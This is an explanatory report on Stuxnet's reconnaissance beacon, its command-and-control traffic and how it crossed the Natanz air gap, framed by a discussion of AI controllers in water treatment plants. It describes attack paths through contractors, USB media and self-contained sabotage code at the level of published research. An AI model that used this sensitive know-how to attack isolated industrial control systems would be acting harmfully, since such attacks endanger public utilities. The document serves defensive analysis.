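# Stuxnet's outbound communication and the case for isolating AI systems in critical infrastructure

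## Control systems, air gaps and AI in industrial plants

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers found in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant even though the plant had no internet connection. Code from the same operation also sent information out. Utilities and factories are now installing AI systems beside the kind of control equipment that Stuxnet attacked. How well does isolation protect a plant when the software inside it is an AI system?

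The answer depends on how a plant's computers fit together. A water treatment plant, for example, might draw water from a river, add a coagulant (a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink), filter the water, add chlorine to kill germs and pump the water to a town. An AI system there might recommend or set the pump speeds and chemical doses.

### How a reading travels up and a command travels down

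Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves. In the water works, a sensor in the intake pipe measures turbidity, the cloudiness of the water, and sends its reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the basic control loop in its 2023 guide to OT security. The controller uses the measurement and a target value, the set point, to generate a command for an actuator, such as a valve, breaker, switch or motor. In the water works, the actuator is often a dosing pump. Such loops run continuously, and one cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

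The supervisory system sits above the PLCs. It is a server that collects readings from the whole site, stores them and raises alarms. In one of NIST's examples, it requests data from the field equipment at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds. It sends the readings to the operator's display, which shows levels, flows and doses. Commands take the same route in reverse. The operator enters a new chlorine dose at the display, the supervisory system sends it to the PLC as a new set point, and the PLC speeds up or slows down the dosing pump.

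Engineers write the PLC's program and load it from a separate engineering computer, outside this route. A set point only gives the PLC a value to aim for, whereas the program determines how the PLC interprets its sensors, which limits it enforces and what it reports to the systems above it. Whoever controls the program can therefore change both what the equipment does and what the operator sees. NIST's list of possible OT incidents includes false information on operators' screens, which an attacker might use to hide unauthorised changes or to provoke a wrong response. Some PLCs have a physical key switch to restrict reprogramming, and NIST advises leaving it in the "Run" position except while someone is reprogramming the device.

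Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the Purdue levels, which run from the machinery at level 0 to the corporate network at level 5. The AI uses in the table come from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies issued in December 2025.

| Purdue level | Equipment | AI uses |
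| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory systems and displays for one process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
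| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data for threats and anomalies |

CISA adds that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while large language models, which read and write text, typically work at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that the plant has exported. In nearly every row, the AI monitors or advises. It gets close to the equipment only at level 1, where it does narrow jobs. Some South Korean water works have already gone much further.

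### Air gaps and the paths that remain

OT systems were originally isolated. According to NIST, the early ones ran their own protocols on specialised hardware and had little in common with office computers. Companies then connected them to business networks, added remote access and switched to standard computers and operating systems, which removed much of that isolation.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a system and outside networks. Isolation is the ability to disconnect a system from all other networks and keep it running. A water treatment plant can stay connected for years and still have isolation if staff can disconnect it and keep treating water. A plant whose dosing depends on a remote service does not have isolation, however good its firewall is.

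Data can also move without a network. An outbound path is any route by which data can leave a system, and an inbound path is any route by which data, instructions or code can enter it. Both include media that people carry by hand. An air-gapped water works normally has both kinds of path. For example, an engineer brings in a new PLC program on a laptop and takes a month of pump records back to the manufacturer. The air gap itself creates some of this traffic, because people have to carry in updates that the software cannot download.

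Attackers who get software into a plant may communicate with it through a command-and-control server, an outside computer that receives the software's messages and can send back instructions or new code. This exchange requires both an outbound and an inbound path. Spying requires an outbound path to deliver what the software has collected, but sabotage may not need one if the code already contains all its instructions when it arrives.

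### Safety and security

Plant engineers distinguish safety from security. Safety means that the process does no physical harm to people or property. Security means that nobody interferes with the plant's computers and data, whether by reading, altering or blocking them. A secure waterworks can still be unsafe if a fouled sensor reads too low and the pump keeps adding chlorine. A security breach can also be harmless to people and property, as when an intruder only copies the pump records.

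An air gap is a security measure that may keep out a person who wants to add too much of a chemical to the water, but it does not correct an AI system that misjudges the dose on its own. NIST warns that security and safety can conflict. A login screen on the operator's display slows down an intruder, but it also slows down an operator who has ten seconds to stop a pump.

### Advising or acting, hosted or on-site

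An advising AI system recommends a setting and leaves the decision to a person, while an acting one changes the setting itself. CISA wants operators to handle the two differently. They can put the recommendations of a "more passive" system through the plant's ordinary procedure for approving changes. With a system that directly influences control, CISA cautions, "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". The distinction is less clear in practice, because an operator who approves every recommendation within a second provides little check. CISA also warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff would need to overrule it.

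Such systems also differ in where they run. A hosted model runs on a provider's computers, and the plant reaches it over a network. To get a coagulant dose from one, the water works has to send out its readings and receive an answer, so it must keep an outbound and an inbound path open for as long as it uses the model. An on-site model runs on the operator's own computers inside the plant and can compute the same dose with no outside connection, though new versions of the model still have to be brought in.

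A plant can become dependent on a hosted AI model without anyone deliberately choosing it. According to CISA, some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. CISA tells buyers to ask vendors whether their products can work on the premises or without continuous access to a vendor's cloud.

### What water utilities already run

K-water, South Korea's state water company, uses AI to control water treatment, and its system is well documented. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes how the system controls eight processes, from the intake valves to disinfection. K-water trains a separate set of models for each process on one to three years of operating data. Every one to five minutes, the models analyse new measurements, and the system then sets valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules. The control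 loop uses conventional machine-learning models, such as random forests (which combine the outputs of many decision trees), and no language models.

Chemical dosing shows the change most clearly. Operators used to test the water in the plant's laboratory, compare the result with a reference table and set the dose by hand. According to Shin, they took over 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river. The software now reads temperature, pH, turbidity and electrical conductivity, assigns the raw water to one of ten types, predicts the right dose with a regression model and runs the dosing equipment. It adjusts the dose as new readings come in. K-water expects the whole programme, which also covers pump scheduling and maintenance, to save nearly $7 million a year.

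It is harder to establish how far people have stepped back. Notes by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government on K-water's pilot plant at Hwaseong record minimal human involvement in the AI-calculated chemical doses. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the plant adjusts to sudden changes, such as muddy water after heavy rain, without relying on manual intervention. But *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* (2026), by MakinaRocks, one of K-water's software suppliers, calls the AI's output "recommendations". It also reports that operators have difficulty following the AI's reasoning, which has limited their trust in it and its adoption. K-water now has the system at 44 plants. At Hwaseong it acts with little human involvement, but staff at some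 of the other plants probably still treat it as an adviser, even if its design allows it to do more.

Shin does not specify whether the control models run inside each plant or elsewhere on K-water's network. K-water's *Devising HRD for Digital Transformation In Waterworks* (2024) lists extending remote control and improving network performance among the steps for building an AI water works. These steps matter for isolation because an AI system can only move a valve that takes commands electronically. Operators who want AI to act on a plant's equipment must first make more of that equipment controllable by software.

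A second K-water project is an advising system. In June 2026 MakinaRocks won a pilot contract to add a language model that explains the control system's decisions to operators, as reported by 이 (2026), in *마키나락스, 수돗물 생산 현장에 생성형 AI 심는다*. Operators will be able to ask for the reasons behind a decision and consult manuals and diagnostic reports in the same place. The model will run on servers at K-water's regional offices, on a closed network with no link to the internet or an outside cloud. This arrangement falls between hosted and on-site, because K-water owns the computers but a treatment plant has to reach them over a connection. If that connection fails, the plant's operators lose access to the explanations.

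Language models have quickly come close to control rooms. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) found no explicit example of generative AI in OT among the reported uses they reviewed in October 2024. K-water placed its order twenty months later. K-water also has a larger plan, announced in October 2025, to develop language models for the water sector with OpenAI, along with frameworks for autonomous plant operations, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025). If a plant used such a model on OpenAI's computers, it would need the standing outside connection that the MakinaRocks project avoids.

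South Korea's K-water is also exporting AI that controls plant processes. It sold its technology to a water works in Ho Chi Minh City in April 2026 and to a second in Hanoi in October, as reported by 주 (2026) in *수자원공사, 베트남에 제2호 AI 정수장 기술 수출…하노이 송둥정수장 도입*. The Hanoi works can produce 300,000 cubic metres of tap water a day, and its AI is meant to predict and control the doses of coagulant and chlorine.

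The imaginary water works borrows K-water's dosing design. After a storm, the river turns brown. The turbidity reading passes from the sensor through the PLC to the supervisory system, and the AI system calculates a higher coagulant dose and a lower speed for the intake pumps. If the AI system only advises, the two figures appear on the operator's display and wait for approval. If it acts, they go immediately to the supervisory system, and the PLC receives them as set points. In both cases, the AI system does not change the PLC's program, which engineers still load from the engineering computer. If staff cut the outside connection during the storm, a hosted model stops responding and someone else has to choose the dose, while an on-site model keeps running whether or not its doses are correct.

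## What is publicly known about Stuxnet's outbound communication

Accounts of the sabotage at Natanz often conflate two largely unrelated flows of data. A small reconnaissance program, called a beacon, mapped the plant's controls and sent its findings to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The worm came later and contacted command-and-control servers from infected computers all over the world. Everything public about the beacon comes from unnamed officials who spoke to one newspaper reporter. The evidence for the server contact is much stronger, because researchers recovered the worm's code and watched its traffic.

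### The operation in order

The chronology comes mainly from Sanger's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), a report in The New York Times. In 2006 Iran was again enriching uranium at Natanz, using centrifuges that spin uranium gas at supersonic speed to separate out the isotope needed for fission. The CIA had been slipping faulty parts into Iran's supplies for years, with little effect. General James Cartwright, who had set up a small cyber unit in the US military, joined intelligence officials in proposing a software attack on the plant's industrial controls. President George W. Bush was sceptical but agreed. The programme's code name was Olympic Games.

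After the beacon had been planted and had reported back, the NSA and Unit 8200, an Israeli military unit with similar skills, wrote the worm. American laboratories tested it on centrifuges of the type Iran used, which Libya had given up along with its own weapons programme. Towards the end of Bush's term, officials spread the wreckage of one centrifuge across a conference table in the White House. People with access to Natanz, some spies and some unwitting, carried the worm inside. The first attacks, in 2008, were small, and the control room saw normal readings while they ran. Barack Obama continued the operation when he took office in January 2009.

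In the summer of 2010 the worm appeared on computers around the world, and outside researchers began to analyse it. Obama asked his advisers whether to shut the operation down, then let it continue. A later version temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Sanger's sources disagreed about the effect. Internal government estimates put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, while some experts pointed out that enrichment had steadily recovered. Kim Zetter, an American journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, is also sceptical. CISAC's *Stuxnet*, a report on her talk at Stanford University, quotes her as saying that the worm had "very little effect" on the nuclear programme and that the attackers should have waited.

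Researchers at Symantec, an American security company, independently dated the software from recovered copies. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) covered the 2009 and 2010 versions. *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) later described an older one.

| Date | According to officials | According to researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2005 | – | Someone registers a server address for Stuxnet 0.5 |
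| 2006 | Bush approves Olympic Games | – |
| November 2007 | – | Someone submits a copy of Stuxnet 0.5 to a public malware-scanning service |
| 2008 | First, small attacks | – |
| June 2009 | – | A new version reaches an Iranian company within a day of its completion |
| March to May 2010 | – | Two further versions reach Iranian companies |
| Summer 2010 | Obama learns that the worm is loose; a later version disables nearly 1,000 centrifuges | An antivirus firm reports the worm on 17 June; Symantec starts monitoring its traffic on 20 July |

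If the 2005 registration belongs to this operation, somebody was preparing for it before the programme began in Sanger's account. The later dates fit his account better. *Fully Operational*, Zetter's (2025) testimony to the US Congress, puts the first infections at Natanz in late 2007, a little before the first centrifuge damage Sanger describes.

### The beacon

To attack the centrifuges, the planners needed to know how the plant's computers controlled them, and they thought a single misunderstood circuit could make the attack fail. To get this information, they had a beacon developed, a small piece of code for the plant's control computers, which were made by the German company Siemens and an Iranian manufacturer. After recording how the computers worked, the beacon had to make a phone-home communication, a message that software inside a system sends to an outside party without the owner's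 consent.

This took months. According to Sanger, the NSA then had maps of the controllers' electronic directories and something close to blueprints of their connections to the underground centrifuges. In a radio interview that GBH (2012) published a few days after the article, he named Unit 8200 as a second recipient.

The public record does not establish how the beacon's report left the plant. Sanger explains that the worm got in through people with physical access. He describes the way out only as "phone home" in his article, and adds in the interview only that the beacon "came back out". His account is evidence that detailed information from a plant with no internet connection reached a distant agency, but not evidence of the route it took.

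Sanger worked on the story for 18 months. He interviewed current and former American, European and Israeli officials who had been involved in the programme, along with outside experts. None let him use their names because the work was still highly classified. These sources were in a position to know about the operation, but they also had some reason to make it sound clever. The article is adapted from Sanger's book *Confront and Conceal*, and he gave the interview as the book came out, so the article, book and interview are one body of reporting and cannot corroborate one another.

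The recovered code supports part of the story. McDonald and colleagues found that Stuxnet 0.5 looks for up to 18 cascades, or groups of linked centrifuges, each with 164 machines in 15 stages, and for labels that match the names of cascade modules at Natanz. Some of those names had appeared in public, but the level of detail means the attackers already knew the plant's layout well by November 2007.

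The code cannot show where the attackers got the plan inside it. A year before Sanger's article, Falliere and colleagues suggested that an insider might have stolen the design documents, or that an early version of Stuxnet or another malicious program might have retrieved them. They labelled both suggestions as speculation. The beacon would fit the second, but the only evidence connecting it to the plan is the officials' word.

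### What the worm sent to its servers

The 2009 and 2010 versions of Stuxnet contacted one of two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, when they ran on a computer with an internet connection. They sent a short encrypted message giving the computer's name, its network addresses, its version of Windows and whether it had the Siemens software that engineers use to program PLCs. Falliere and colleagues worked out the message's contents by taking apart copies of the worm. The information about the Siemens software was probably the most useful to the attackers, because it could point them to a plant's engineering computer.

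This message contains much less information than the beacon's report. It identifies a computer but does not show how a plant works. *Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, also describes espionage functions that collected information about Siemens project files, in which engineers keep a plant's control programs. In the message Falliere and colleagues reconstructed, the only trace of such a file is a short text that seems to identify it.

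A server could also reply with new code, which the worm would run on the infected computer. The attackers could therefore have updated Stuxnet, added other tools or given it new server addresses. By February 2011, Falliere and colleagues had not detected the attackers sending any such code or seen a copy of the worm with changed addresses. The channel did carry data out, but it is unknown whether the attackers ever used it to send anything in.

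Most later accounts repeat figures from Symantec's monitoring of this traffic. In the ten weeks to 29 September 2010, Symantec recorded about 100,000 infected computers. They contacted the servers from more than 40,000 external internet addresses in over 155 countries. There were fewer addresses than computers because the computers in an office usually share one external address. About 60% of the infected computers were in Iran.

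These numbers include only computers that could reach the servers, so a machine on an isolated network could carry the worm for years without being counted. Falliere and colleagues thought the key computer at the target was unlikely to have outbound internet access, and that this was why the attackers built everything needed for the sabotage into the worm itself. Most of the 100,000 computers counted were therefore not the attackers' target.

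Other estimates are higher. Kaspersky writes of hundreds of thousands of infected computers, and Zetter told Congress that the worm had spread to millions, though she added that nobody knows the exact number. Symantec's figure is lower partly because of what it leaves out and partly because it stops in September 2010. The monitoring also began about thirteen months after the 2009 version started circulating. The attackers have not published their records of what the servers received in that time.

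Reports of new infections from Iran stopped on 22 August 2010. Falliere and colleagues thought that Iran had most likely blocked outward connections to the servers, and that the worm had not stopped spreading. They inferred this from the absence of reports, but the inference is reasonable because an outbreak is unlikely to end across a whole country on one day.

Such a block stops infected computers from reporting and fetching new code, but it does not remove the worm or stop it from spreading between machines inside the country. The block also cut off researchers, who had been using the same traffic to find infected organisations and help warn them. Symantec's count leaves out new infections in Iran for its last five weeks, so the country's real share of infections was probably above 60%.

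### Stuxnet 0.5

The oldest known version of the worm had been in a scanning service's collection since 2007, but researchers recognised it only after the later versions had become famous. It closed valves to build up pressure in the centrifuges, whereas the later versions changed how fast the centrifuges spun.

The operators of Stuxnet 0.5 rented four servers for it from commercial hosting companies in the United States, Canada, France and Thailand. According to McDonald and colleagues, the program first notified a server that it had infected a computer. It then made a second request, after which it could download and run an update if one was available. It had no other contact with the servers, so the attackers could replace it with a newer version but could not direct it step by step.

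Symantec judged that Stuxnet's final target was very probably cut off from the internet, so the worm had to work there without remote instructions. Updates could still arrive indirectly. If someone brought a newer copy into an isolated network, for example on a USB stick, the other infected computers on that network could update themselves from that copy.

The programmers also set Stuxnet 0.5 to stop contacting its servers after 11 January 2009, although it went on spreading until 4 July of that year. Monitoring the servers between those dates would not have revealed its new infections. McDonald and colleagues found the gap interesting but did not explain it. They also note that other versions of Stuxnet have not been recovered, so the available code shows only part of what the operation's software could send or receive.

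### Who was behind it

Neither the United States nor Israel has acknowledged the operation, and the press and Congress still hedge their statements about it. In July 2025, shortly before a House subcommittee hearing on Stuxnet's fifteenth anniversary, the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop attributed the operation to the two governments "according to independent reports". In the record of that hearing, the House Homeland Security Committee's *Fully Operational* (2026), the chairman uses "reportedly" even for the destruction of 1,000 centrifuges.

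The code does not establish who wrote it. Falliere and colleagues found a number in the worm that could be read as a date significant in Iranian Jewish history, but they warned readers against drawing conclusions from it because attackers naturally want to implicate someone else. The case against the two governments rests on what officials told reporters. The case is strong for a secret operation, and few people who write about Stuxnet now doubt it, but nobody can check it the way a laboratory can check what the worm sent to its servers.

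The technical evidence about the target has improved over time. In early 2011, Falliere and colleagues could conclude only that the worm targeted an industrial control system, likely in Iran, such as a gas pipeline or a power plant. Kaspersky, which excluded the oldest version from its analysis, was still unsure in 2014 whether the centrifuges were at Natanz or another site. The labels inside Stuxnet 0.5 make Natanz by far the most likely site.

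### Whether the worm escaped from Natanz

According to Sanger, officials told Obama that the 2010 outbreak began when an error in the code let the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. On their account, the engineer then left the air-gapped plant at Natanz, unaware that the computer was infected, and connected it to the internet. The worm copied itself around the world because it failed to detect that its environment had changed. Sanger had once assumed that intelligence officials released the worm outside the plant in the hope that it would get in, but he said in the GBH interview that "we had it backward."

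The recovered copies suggest that his first account was closer to the truth. Stuxnet kept a log inside itself of each computer it infected, so every copy contains the chain of machines it has passed through. Falliere and colleagues gathered 3,280 different copies and reconstructed about 12,000 infections from them. All of these led back to ten initial infections at five organisations with a presence in Iran, the earliest in June 2009 and the last in May 2010. Liam O Murchu, one of Falliere's colleagues, concluded that every infection had begun outside Natanz, as Grooten reported in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014).

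Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines* overstated this finding by tracing all the more than 100,000 known infections to ten computers. Symantec's evidence covers only the 12,000 infections, and there were fewer than ten computers, because the attackers appear to have infected one of them in both 2009 and 2010.

Kaspersky examined more than 2,000 copies of Stuxnet from its own collection and identified the five organisations. Four were Iranian industrial automation companies: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth was probably Kala Electric, which had developed and tested Iran's centrifuges, though the name in the log could also refer to another firm. The worldwide outbreak started at Behpajooh. The worm infected a computer there on 23 March 2010, and on 24 April it spread to a network that most likely belonged to Iran's largest steelmaker.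 The steelmaker dealt with dozens of other enterprises, and within two or three months the worm was on thousands of systems. By July this branch of the infection had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

Zetter's book, published the same day, gives a similar account. Goodin, who covered it for the technology site Ars Technica, quotes her explanation that the attackers probably chose the companies because they were contractors connected to Natanz, and that infected employees would carry the worm to the plant. Eleven years later, Zetter testified to Congress that the attackers had needed an insider to deliver the code. The two statements may concern different versions, since she dates the first infections at the plant to 2007 and the company logs begin in 2009. She blames the outbreak on the attackers, who she says "got reckless" and gave the later version too many ways to spread.

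Schneier's *Another Stuxnet Post* relays two objections to Sanger's account from Larry Constantine, a software engineer. Constantine argued that Stuxnet could not have escaped over the internet, because it could copy itself only across local networks and on removable media. Falliere and colleagues confirm that its methods of spreading worked only locally. Sanger's engineer would therefore have had to join another local network or share a USB stick for the worm to spread. Constantine also claimed that the worm was never widespread, but Symantec counted infected computers in more than 155 countries.

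The logs are also incomplete. They cover 12,000 infections, about an eighth of those Symantec had counted by September 2010, and come only from the copies researchers managed to collect, so a chain that began inside Natanz could have gone unrecorded. But the logs are physical evidence, and the infections they record are enough to explain the outbreak without a leak from the plant. Sanger's version is a secondhand account of a briefing. He may well have reported it accurately, but the officials who gave it were unsure of their facts. One told Obama that he thought the Israelis had modified the code, and that he did not know whether Americans had been part of it.

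Spread from Iranian contractors is thus the better-supported explanation. If this is right, the 2010 outbreak did not come from Natanz, and the beacon's report is the only published case of the operation's software sending information out of the plant.

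## What Stuxnet shows about the limits of an air gap

Natanz had no internet connection, yet the attackers learned how the plant worked, got their code inside and damaged centrifuges. The air gap may still have had some effect, because spying, updating the code and sabotage need different paths, and a gap can hinder one of them while barely affecting another.

### Which functions needed a path

| Function | Path across the gap | Evidence |
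| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconnaissance | Outbound | Officials describe the beacon; the worm's code reflects detailed knowledge of the plant |
| Delivering the worm | Inbound, once | Officials and researchers agree that people carried it |
| Updating the worm | Inbound, for each new version | The recovered code can update itself, and several versions exist |
| Sabotage | None while it ran | The recovered code contains the whole attack |
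| Reporting infections | Outbound | Researchers watched the traffic, but only from computers with internet access |

Whoever did the reconnaissance needed a way to get information out of the plant, and the beacon was probably not their only source. In *To kill a centrifuge*, the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner argues that the attackers needed knowledge of the plant's design and operation that nobody could get just by analysing network traffic and computer settings at Natanz. They even understood the small controllers that regulated gas pressure in each stage of the cascades. Some of this knowledge may have left the plant in documents or in people's heads.

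Stuxnet didn't need a live connection to carry out the sabotage, because the worm contained everything required for the attack. Falliere and colleagues thought the key computer was probably offline, because engineers often program PLCs from computers that aren't connected even to the plant's internal network.

Stuxnet's code on the PLC also triggered the attack without a command from outside. Zetter and Langner agree on this but describe the trigger differently. According to Zetter, the older version recorded normal operation for 30 days, then closed valves for two hours or until the pressure reached five times its normal level. It waited another 30 days before repeating the sequence. According to Langner, the code monitored the process and attacked when a rare combination of conditions occurred.

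Other attackers have used a live link. In 2015, as Zetter told Congress, hackers cut off 60 electrical substations in Ukraine and left about a quarter of a million customers without power. They issued the commands by hand in real time, which an air gap would have prevented. The software used in a second attack on Ukraine's grid a year later could have carried out its commands automatically. An air gap therefore blocks live remote control, but attackers who know enough about the plant in advance don't need that control.

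### People and equipment carry data both ways

Sanger's sources said that an unwitting Iranian brought the worm into Natanz. ProPublica quotes one of them as saying that "there is always an idiot around", meaning somebody careless with USB sticks. Langner's explanation is more worrying because it involves people doing their ordinary jobs rather than one careless employee.

Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* quotes Langner, who argues that the attackers got around the defences at Natanz by infecting contractors, "soft targets with legitimate access to ground zero". Even contractors that took security seriously could not match the plant's protection. Their staff eventually carried laptops and USB sticks into the plant and connected them to its most critical systems, and the guards had no reason to stop them. Langner adds that almost every industrial or military site with control systems depends on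 such firms, many of which do a narrow engineering task well but are bad at computer security. Experts had worried about malicious insiders for years, but he thinks they had overlooked insiders who helped an attacker unknowingly.

The five companies that researchers identified from the worm's infection logs fit well with the explanation that it entered Natanz from a contractor's computer, but no published log records that step. Accounts differ on whether the carrier knew about the worm, but in all of them the carrier had permission to enter, and an air gap does not stop someone with that permission.

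The evidence that data left Natanz is weaker, because the beacon's route is unknown and the worm probably did not escape from the plant. But the worm's infection logs show how information can travel without a network. Each copy logged the names of the networks it had passed through, and Falliere and colleagues used these names to distinguish the five targeted organisations. Anyone who obtained a copy that had left an isolated plant on a USB stick could also have read its log. There is no evidence that the attackers collected information this way.

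Iran also released some information itself. Official press photographs of a presidential visit to Natanz in 2008 showed a monitoring screen with a dot for each centrifuge, green if it was running and grey if the protection system had isolated it. The published photographs and video from the plant appeared too late to help with the version of the worm that was circulating in 2007, but Langner, an outsider, used them to learn a good deal about the air-gapped control system.

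### Slower and thinner communication

The air gap made communication slow. For the 2009 and 2010 versions, Falliere and colleagues measured the time between the programmers finishing a copy and its first infection of a computer. The shortest interval was 12 hours and the longest was 28 days, with an average of 19 days and a median of 26. These figures are approximate because computer clocks can be wrong.

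They also cover only the first part of the worm's route, to computers at outside companies. A copy still had to get from there to Natanz, and nobody has published how long that took or how many copies arrived. The attackers may not have known either. They infected one of the five organisations three times and another twice between June 2009 and May 2010. If the attackers were getting no reports from the plant, repeated attempts would have improved their chances, though they may just have wanted to deliver newer versions.

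The air gap also made the worm hard to adjust, since the attackers could not direct it step by step. Langner notes that Iran later altered the number of centrifuges and enrichment stages in each cascade, and that these changes would have made the valve attack useless. An attacker with a live link could have noticed the changes and adjusted the code, but at Natanz the attackers would have had to get new information out, rewrite the worm and have someone carry it in again.

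Sanger's article, as quoted in *Olympische Spiele*, a report by the German site netzpolitik.org, describes two newer versions of the worm hitting Natanz in the weeks after Obama decided to continue. If the officials were right, the attackers could still get new code into the plant within weeks, even after the worm had become public knowledge. We can't settle whether this happened from the forensic record, because the last version that Falliere and colleagues describe dates from April 2010, before the worm's discovery, and researchers may never have recovered the later ones.

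### What blocking outbound traffic did

Iran probably blocked connections to the worm's servers in August 2010, which provided a rough test of what an outbound block can do. The block clearly stopped infected computers there from reporting to the servers. It also stopped the servers from sending them new code, though the attackers may never have used them for that.

The worm stayed on the computers it had already infected. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Updates Through P2P Communications* reports that copies of the worm could still update one another inside a network after the outside servers went offline.

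The test is incomplete because nobody outside Iran could observe what happened next on the infected machines, so the conclusion that the worm kept working rests on its design. Falliere and colleagues also observed that worms of this kind usually keep spreading through unpatched computers. The programmers of Stuxnet 0.5 let it keep spreading for months after it stopped contacting its servers, so they evidently did not think it needed them.

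The block also hurt defenders, because Symantec could no longer see new infections in Iran. If the attackers' servers were already offline by then, the block did little to hinder the attackers but deprived everyone else of useful warnings. A plant that cuts its outbound traffic therefore needs a way to monitor its own network from inside.

### The "air gap myth"

Some engineers think the idea of an air gap is misleading. Eric Byres, a controls engineer and security practitioner, argued this in a column for the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. He describes a plant that unplugs the cable between its control system and its business network. A consultant then sends new control logic to fix a design flaw that has been causing stoppages. A security update comes out for the software that staff use to read their manuals, and the laboratory sends a better process recipe. The plant also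 needs operating-system patches, new antivirus data and help from its suppliers.

No company can refuse all of these, so an engineer loads the files onto a USB stick or a laptop and carries them in. Byres argues that cutting the network connection creates new pathways that are "more difficult to manage and just as easy to infect". He also found that the equipment makers had lost faith in air gaps. Siemens recommended one in a security notice about its PLCs but removed the advice a few months later. Its director of industrial security services publicly called the completely isolated control system "history".

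Byres quotes Sean McGurk, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity and communications centre, as evidence that true air gaps are rare. McGurk's teams had assessed hundreds of private companies and never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

These figures concern plants that never had an air gap, even if their managers believed they did. They are a good reason to check whether a plant's gap is real, but they do not show that a real gap fails. Byres allows for exceptions, such as the thermostat in his house and possibly the controls of nuclear reactors. Natanz is probably an exception like the reactors, so Stuxnet is weak evidence about how many ordinary plants are separate. It is much better evidence for his other claim, that even a separate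 plant has to let files in.

Langner agrees with Byres about the remedy. He cites the emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and security patches after Stuxnet as a sign that people had failed to understand the attack. Later malware has also reached isolated networks.

### What the gap cost the attackers

Defenders of air gaps can reply that Natanz was very hard to attack. According to the usual account, two governments spent years on it. Falliere and colleagues estimated that one full development cycle may have taken five to ten core programmers six months, not counting managers and testers. The attackers also used several software flaws still unknown to the manufacturers. Zetter told Congress that such flaws turned up in only about a dozen of the 12 million malicious programs that security firms then examined each year. She took the attackers' willingness to use up so many at once as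 a sign of how determined, or desperate, they were to reach their target.

The air gap accounts for only part of this expense. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like unreliable equipment. He says they had to build a working copy of a centrifuge cascade and run it with real uranium gas. Someone who wanted a visible disaster could skip most of that work, so Stuxnet's cost is a poor guide to the cost of attacking another air-gapped plant.

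The air gap probably did contribute to the worm's discovery, though. Someone had to place the early version on a computer at the target or bring it in with an infected project file. The later versions could spread by themselves, and Langner infers from this that the attackers may have lost access to the people who had been carrying the code. Alternatively, he suggests, different contractors whom the attackers could not reach directly may have installed the equipment they now wanted to damage. Either way, the attackers had to rely on the worm spreading into the target by itself. It spread far beyond Iran, and researchers found it. Langner also thinks the attackers had become less worried about detection, so lack of access may be only part of the explanation.

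Byres is right that an air gap leaves paths open and that wrongly believing one exists is dangerous. But his claim that the remaining paths are "just as easy to infect" does not fit Natanz, where the attackers needed people with access to the plant. In 2013 Zetter wrote about a researcher whose automated scan of the internet found 30,000 systems that anyone could enter without a password, including two hydroelectric plants in New York. Such a scan could not have found the air-gapped systems at Natanz.

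An air gap helps against attackers who work only over the internet, and it slows down the others. How much it slows them is uncertain, because Stuxnet is a single case and became famous by succeeding. Failed attempts on other air-gapped plants would mostly have gone unnoticed or unreported.

### The House hearing of July 2025

Fifteen years after the worm's discovery, a US House subcommittee asked four witnesses what had changed. Zetter testified that the air gap had made Natanz difficult to reach, while much American infrastructure is directly connected to the internet and poorly protected. She was more worried about these systems than about another Stuxnet, since an attacker can disrupt them without a precision weapon.

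Zetter's main example was Colonial Pipeline, which carries 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In 2021 criminals locked the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. The company said it kept its office and control networks separate, but it shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline for fear that the attack would spread between them. Zetter concluded that the company cannot have been very confident in the separation. Its chief executive also said that staff could run the pipeline by hand only on a small scale, if part of it went down. The company could disconnect its control system but could not then keep the whole pipeline working, so it did not have full isolation.

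Tatyana Bolton, who represents a coalition of companies in industrial cybersecurity, wanted plants to separate their control networks from their office networks physically and logically, so that the controls keep running if attackers take over the office. She also described how hard it can be to know what to disconnect. When investigators asked a pipeline operator about its network ports, or connection points, staff showed them the ones in a single room. The investigators used the operator's internet bills to find more than 10,000 open, unprotected ports.

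Robert Lee, the head of the industrial security company Dragos, put less trust in barriers. In written answers after the hearing, printed in *Fully Operational*, he called defences that rely on a secure perimeter "obsolete" because skilled attackers get past them and can stay undetected for months or years. He estimated that companies monitor only about 10% of the country's infrastructure for intruders, and he told the subcommittee that most operators still could not detect Stuxnet. Dragos sells monitoring systems, so Lee has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is consistent with the lesson of Iran's block. He also warned that companies were already connecting AI to control networks to collect data, which gives attackers another way in.

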